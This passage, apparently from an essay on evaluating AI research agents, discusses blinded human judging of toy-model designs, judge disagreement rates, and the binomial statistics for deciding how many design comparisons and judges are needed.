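For each phenomenon, a judge sees two designs and says which one better shows what the phenomenon depends on. She should not see how the predictions turned out, so that the results don't influence her choice. If judges prefer the agent's designs but the predictions fail, the agent is better at writing persuasive explanations than at designing toy models.

Individual judgments of research are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a survey in which 50 people with graduate degrees compared pairs of research reports written by AI. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time.

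A language model would be a cheaper judge than a person, and in the same survey a model matched individual people's choices 68% of the time. But *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) warns that a model judge can be more consistent than people because it relies on irrelevant cues. Averaging many such judgments would not correct the error. Language models could help screen out broken designs, but people should make the final comparison.

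### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the organisers test 20 phenomena, with one pair of designs for each. If judges have no real preference, each pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and the probability that the agent's design wins k or more of the 20 pairs is

P(k or more) = [C(20, k) + C(20, k+1) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 20. For 15 or more wins this is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 0.021. For 14 or more it is about 0.058. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the agent therefore needs 15 wins, and the organisers have to fix that number beforehand. Otherwise, 14 wins will tempt somebody to call the result close enough.

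Each of the 20 pairs has to cover a different phenomenon. Having 20 judges compare a single pair can show that one design is better than the other, but not that the agent would do well on a new phenomenon.

We can therefore conclude little from two cases. An agent with no advantage would win both with probability 1/4 and lose both with the same probability. Even four wins out of four would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so no result from fewer than five pairs can meet the threshold. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations explained what was wrong with the two papers they rejected, so those rejections are more informative than two coin tosses, but only about those two papers.

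Noisy judges can also hide a real advantage. Suppose each judge independently picks the better design with probability q. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the 58% agreement in the survey implies

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.58

which gives q = 0.7. Now suppose the agent's design really is better in all 20 pairs. With one judge per pair, it would still reach 15 wins only about 42% of the time. Taking the majority of three judges raises this to about 75%, and of five judges to about 91%. Specialists in toy models may agree more often than the people in that survey, in which case fewer judges would do. If they share the same mistaken tastes, though, adding judges will help less than this calculation suggests.

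A draw is even harder to interpret. If judges prefer the agent's design to the human one in 10 of 20 pairs, the 95% interval for their rate of preferring the agent's designs runs from about 27% to 73%, which is too wide to show that the agent is as good as people. Showing that the two are roughly equal would take hundreds of pairs, and there may not be that many unpublished phenomena with a human-designed toy model to compare against.
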